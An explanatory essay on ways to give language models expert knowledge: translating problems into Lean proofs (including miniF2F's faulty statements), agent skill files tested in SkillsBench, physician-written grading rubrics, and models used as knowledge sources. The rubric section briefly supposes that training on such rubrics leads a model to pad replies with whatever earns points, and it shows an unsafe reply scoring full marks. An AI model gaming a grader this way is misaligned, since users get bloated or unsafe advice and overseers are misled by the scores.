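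Either way, somebody has to notice a wrong answer before correcting it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims to have the program recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. One simple approach would be to compare each new case with the earlier ones that led to the same conclusion, and to warn the user if any value lies outside their range. A skin-disease program that recorded body temperature would then warn the user about a patient at 12°C, but one that recorded only spots and their colour would detect nothing unusual about the car.

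## Expert knowledge supplied to language models

Developers don't have to encode the fact that cars don't catch measles for a current language model, because it was trained on far more text about cars and diseases than Cyc's engineers could ever have encoded. It can also process an adviser's remarks in ordinary English. This changes the work at each stage of preparing expert knowledge.

During elicitation, the engineer can skip most textbook material and ask about local practice, exceptions and the thresholds an expert actually uses. A language model can also conduct the interview. Explication is still necessary, because a term like "huddled up" is as vague to a model as it is to a farmer, but formalisation becomes optional.

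Lost knowledge is also harder to detect with a language model. If the barn program has no rule about a single cold pen, it visibly gives no advice. A language model that never received the adviser's remark about draughts will usually answer anyway, from general knowledge about livestock. The answer may be right, but the farmer can't tell which parts came from the adviser, so an unwarranted addition can take the place of the missing remark without anyone noticing.

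Developers combine experts' knowledge with language models in four main ways. The model can translate text into logic for another program to reason with. Experts can write procedures for the model to follow, or they can write criteria for grading its answers. The model can also replace the expert as the source of knowledge.

### Translating text into logic

Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by a machine. Its attraction is that a solver or proof checker can then do the reasoning, or check it, without the slips a language model might make. Earlier examples came from law, but mathematics offers larger tests because of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The process has four steps:

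1. Somebody states a problem in English.
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement.
3. A model writes a proof of that statement.
4. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so if the English was translated wrongly, the result can be a valid proof of a different theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel a "trust boundary" because people have to check everything before and after it by other means.

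A problem in miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition and textbook problems, shows how a translation can go wrong. The problem asks for a proof that, for a real number *r*:

```
if    ∛r + 1/∛r = 3
then  r³ + 1/r³ = 5778
```

This is true, because cubing the first line gives r + 1/r = 3³ − 3×3 = 18, and cubing again gives 18³ − 3×18 = 5778. The formal version used the general power function in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. For negative numbers, that function does not give the cube root taught in school, so the cube root of −8 comes out as 1 instead of −2. This means *r* ≈ −143.6 also meets the condition, because the function returns about 2.618 for its cube root, and 2.618 + 1/2.618 = 3. But r³ + 1/r³ is then about minus three million, not 5778.

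The formal version is false, so no model could have proved it. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) formally proved that it is false and corrected it by defining the root as it is taught in school. They checked the whole collection by hand and found that the English and Lean statements differed in more than half the problems. Sixteen of the formal statements were unprovable, and many others were easier than the originals, for instance because they left out part of the question or gave away the answer.

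Such faults can change a model's score considerably. Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate the test problems and another prove them, then scored the proofs in two ways.

| Version of miniF2F | Greatly simplified problems count | They do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Repaired | 74.2% | 69.7% |

On the original version, more than a third of the apparent successes were proofs of problems much easier than the ones in the competitions.

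Automated judges may miss such differences. A language model rated about 97 per cent of one translator's output as correct, but Lean experts accepted only 66 per cent. Part of this gap may arise because the translator had up to 128 attempts at each problem, while the experts looked only at the first one that Lean could read. A judge that wrongly passes one bad translation in 20 will almost certainly pass at least one of 128 bad ones. When the translator had only one attempt at each problem, the automated judge was usually stricter than the experts.

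Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, including miniF2F. They found 398 faults that a computer could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of the faults were unproved assumptions in the files of one collection, ProverBench. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 faults among 5,560 problems.

Some faults come from conventions that a mathematician would not expect. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is also 0. A program can flag such expressions, but it can't easily detect that a translator forgot to specify that a space has finitely many dimensions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches of meaning in 92 problems, it found 91 per cent of the known errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to check them all.

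Their checks also reported eight confirmed faults in each repaired version of miniF2F, three of them counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues had written a proof for every problem, and a statement with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample. The audited copies may have differed from the versions Ospanov's group proved, or one of the two checks may have been wrong.

False formal statements lower a model's score, and weakened ones raise it. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, two models that had solved none of them solved some, one solving three and the other two. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

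Even a correct formal statement can be attached to the wrong claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the same post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who sees a paper and Lean code together may assume that it does.

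### Why the Riemann hypothesis was different

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

They could do this quickly because nobody had to read the proof to know what it proved. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of one half. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The communities put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem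 matched it exactly. Several proof checkers then verified the proof.

The definitions were also in use before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe building this part of the library, including the formal statement of the hypothesis, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, where a badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble.

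Experts outside mathematics rarely have definitions as widely agreed as that of the zeta function. Two doctors may disagree about which patients are "frail", and no library contains a vetted definition of the term. A solver could prove that a treatment plan follows the formal version of a guideline, but someone would still have to ask the panel that wrote the guideline whether the formal version matches what they meant.

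The proof also reverses the usual order of explication and formalisation. Mathematicians have a formal version that a machine can check, but not yet a full account that people can follow. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the proof to 13 hypotheses that it does not yet prove. These gaps in the guide do not make the theorem less certain, but mathematicians need the explication to use the proof's ideas elsewhere.

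### Procedures for agents

Experts can also write down how to do a task and leave the text as it is. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line, then reads the instructions when it needs them. One common format is the "skill", a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens those that look relevant. The livestock adviser's might begin like this:

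```
COLD ANIMALS
Use when a farmer reports that housed animals seem cold.

1. Ask how many pens are affected.
2. If every pen is affected, check the insulation.
3. If only one is, look for a draught there first.

Do not use if any animal has a fever. Advise calling a vet.
```

This explicates the knowledge but hardly formalises it, so the agent has to work out whether a farmer's "most of the pens" is closer to step 2 or step 3.

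*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent on 87 tasks, such as analysing laboratory data and detecting network intrusions, from eight fields. Each task had a program to test the result. Eighteen combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times with the relevant skills and three times without. The skills came from public collections or contributors' experience and had to cover a class of problems rather than give the answer to one.

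The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data. On one intrusion-detection task, the agent's pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 per cent.

The average probably overstates how much a skill would help with an ordinary task, because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The study also had no control in which agents received an equal amount of irrelevant text. The researchers call these skills "curated", which means that people selected and reviewed them, not that a leading expert wrote each one.

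Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks.

| Agent | No skill | Skill the model wrote | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Their lack of expert knowledge was only part of the problem. Some of the skills contained errors stated as fact. In other cases the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points.

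A model can do much better if a program keeps improving its skills. *Skill^∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7 per cent with automatically optimised skills, 56.4 per cent with the curated ones and 45.5 per cent with none. The comparison somewhat favours the optimised skills, which were specific to each task, whereas the curated ones had to be useful for a whole class of tasks. Still, people no longer have a clear lead in writing such files, at least where a program can test the results. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the tasks have changed between versions of the benchmark (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

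Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7 points. These were different tasks, so the longest documents may have accompanied the hardest problems. But an expert who tries to write down everything may make the two or three facts the model lacked hard to find. The most useful skills contained details an agent could not easily guess, such as suitable default settings, quirks in a data source and the exact format of a file.

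The conditions under which a procedure applies are what is typically lost. Li and colleagues examined tasks on which agents did worse with a skill than without it. They found that some skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen, or sent it to a tool it could not debug. In each case the skill gave one correct procedure but not when to use it or what to do if it failed. They recommend that every skill include its limits and a simpler alternative.

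The scores are weak evidence of this harm. Thirteen of the 87 tasks had a lower pass rate with skills, but the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points. With three attempts for each of 18 combinations, that is four fewer passes in 54 attempts, which could easily be chance. The records of what the agents did are better evidence.

Writing a skill also depends on what the expert can put into words and thinks to mention. Surgeons who leave out steps when they teach would probably leave them out of a skill too. A model can fill in a step it knows from textbooks, but not one that only the surgeon's hospital uses.

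### Rubrics for grading answers

An expert may find it easier to judge an answer than to write a general procedure. A rubric turns such judgements into a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Developers use rubrics to compare and train models.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this to medicine. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the model's reply in each. A criterion can be worth up to 10 points, or cost up to 10 if it describes a fault. Another language model decides which criteria a reply meets:

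```
score =  points for all the criteria met, including negative ones
         --------------------------------------------------------
         total of the positive points available
```

Suppose the livestock adviser writes three criteria for a reply to a farmer with one cold pen:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks whether other pens are affected | +4 |
| Suggests looking for a draught | +6 |
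| Recommends insulating the whole barn | −5 |

A reply that asks about the other pens and then recommends insulation scores (4 − 5)/10, or −10 per cent. One that asks the same question, mentions draughts and suggests an open-flame heater on the straw scores 100 per cent. The adviser would have objected to the heater at once but did not think to write a criterion about it. A rubric therefore loses whatever its author did not anticipate, and training a model on it does not discourage those mistakes. Such training also encourages the model to mention everything that might earn points, even if the farmer needs a short answer.

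OpenAI found that the grading model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That is reassuring about the grader, but the physicians did not always agree on whether a reply met a criterion. "Explains the risk clearly", for example, leaves as much to judgement as "huddled up". Even when graders agree that a reply meets a criterion, the criterion may be medically wrong. Critics have objected that HealthBench relies on physicians' opinions instead of the best clinical evidence, so it may turn regional habits into a standard.

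Rubrics have an advantage over general rules because each criterion is tied to a particular conversation, and so to the circumstances that made it appropriate. Ripple-down rules are similarly stored with the case that prompted them. The drawback is that an expert has to judge many conversations, and the criteria for one may not apply to another.

### The model as the source

An engineer may be able to do without the expert if a language model already contains textbook knowledge. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) tried to build expert systems this way in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Their program prompts a language model for concepts related to a topic and the relations among them, then does the same for each new concept. It writes the answers as facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. When the topic is Plato, the facts include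 works he wrote, people he influenced and parts of his philosophy.

To test factual accuracy, the researchers built knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy and checked ten random lines from each against reference works. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of the 250 lines right, and GPT-4.1 got 249.

These figures are weaker evidence about expertise than they seem. The topics were famous, such as Kafka and the French Revolution, and many texts cover them. For every concept it finds, the program also writes one line declaring it a concept and another marking it as "related to" the previous one, and such lines are hard to get wrong. Some of the lines in the files were ordinary program instructions rather than facts about the topic.

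A second test used only facts that the researchers could look up in Wikidata, a public database, such as a person's date of birth or who wrote a book. A program automatically matched 36 of the 76 facts. Most of the apparent contradictions came from errors in the matching, such as taking *Hamlet* to be the 1948 film. After correcting these errors and excluding 14 facts that they could not check, Garrido-Merchán and Puente report that 60 of the remaining 62 facts were accurate (96.8 per cent).

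Neither test measured what the knowledge bases left out. A knowledge base could contain 300 true lines about Plato and omit his most important argument. The format also leaves out conditions. A fact such as "tetracycline causes tooth discolouration" would pass a check against a textbook, but it omits the age at which the risk ends. Garrido-Merchán and Puente keep the model's explanation beside each relation as a comment, which a person can read but the reasoner does not use. To test whether the knowledge bases would run, they loaded 25 of them and queried each for a single concept, but they did not test them on problems.

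Specialists were less satisfied when they judged a whole ontology instead of single facts. In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models*, Soares and Wassermann (2026) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to organise knowledge of Brazil's maritime territory, known as the Blue Amazon. Their program starts from one concept, prompts the model for narrower ones, has the model check them and adds them to the hierarchy. Five specialists in fields such as oceanography assessed 20 of the results, with the needs of an elementary school pupil in mind.

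None of the generated ontologies was fully satisfactory without refinement. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, both models received an average overall grade of about 2.8. The specialists found invented terms, wrong groupings and the same concept entered twice, once in the singular and once in the plural. GPT-4 covered more but often went into too much detail. Most of the specialists still found the automation useful, although one thought building the ontology by hand would be preferable.

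The results also depended on trivial details of the request:

| Starting concept given to GPT-4 | Concepts produced |
|---|---|
| Brazilian coastal ecosystems | 19 |
| Brazilian Coastal ecosystems | 51 |
| Coastal ecosystems, first run | 62 |
| Coastal ecosystems, second run | 94 |

The capital C may not have caused the difference between the first two rows, since the last two differ by 32 concepts even though nothing changed between them. GPT-3.5 produced no narrower concepts when it started from "Blue Amazon" itself.

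Soares and Wassermann ran these experiments in 2024, and both models are now far behind the best available. Current models would very likely invent fewer terms and cover the subject better. But a project that uses a model as its source still needs an expert to check its output. The specialists in the study could recognise an invented term because they knew the real ones, whereas an engineer without that knowledge might have accepted it.

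The two studies do not really conflict. One checked isolated facts about well-known subjects, while the other assessed whether a set of concepts was complete, well organised and suitable for a purpose. A model can do very well on the first test and poorly on the second. Neither study tested knowledge that experts have never written down, which no model can have learned from text.

### Prose or checkable rules?

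SkillsBench supports the view that formalising expert knowledge may be pointless if agents can work from a page of English. Its skills improved results in all eight fields without anyone first building an ontology or encoding a textbook, as Project Halo's teams had to. Prose can also keep words such as "usually" and "consider" as the expert used them.

But a model can read an instruction and still fail to follow it correctly. Even with curated skills, the best combination in SkillsBench failed about a third of its attempts. Newer models will fail less often, but a hospital would still struggle to show in advance that a model will apply an instruction to every patient. A rule interpreter always gives the same answer for the same facts, and an engineer can trace that answer to a particular rule. Garrido-Merchán and Puente make this case for Prolog, since an expert can find a false statement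 and correct it once for every future case.

Consistency helps only if the rules are right. Some problems in miniF2F were misstated but still checkable, and researchers used them for years. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is broadly optimistic about AI and formalisation, but warns that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. If rushing is a danger in mathematics, it is a greater one in medicine or law, where definitions are usually less clear.

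Prose and formal rules can also be combined. Many of the most useful skills in SkillsBench included scripts, which are formal, and programs graded every task. An engineer can leave most of an expert's advice in prose and formalise only the parts that have clear definitions and serious consequences, such as the rule about tetracycline. A model could read the explanation about children's teeth and discuss it with the physician, while a separate program blocks any tetracycline prescription for a child under eight unless the physician confirms an exception. Advice that depends on whether a patient is "frail" is better left in prose, because the term has no agreed definition.

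Such a program is only as reliable as the facts it receives, and a language model may supply them. If a doctor dictates "She's forty-one" about a feverish six-year-old and the model records 41 as her age instead of her temperature, the program will apply the tetracycline rule as written and allow the prescription.
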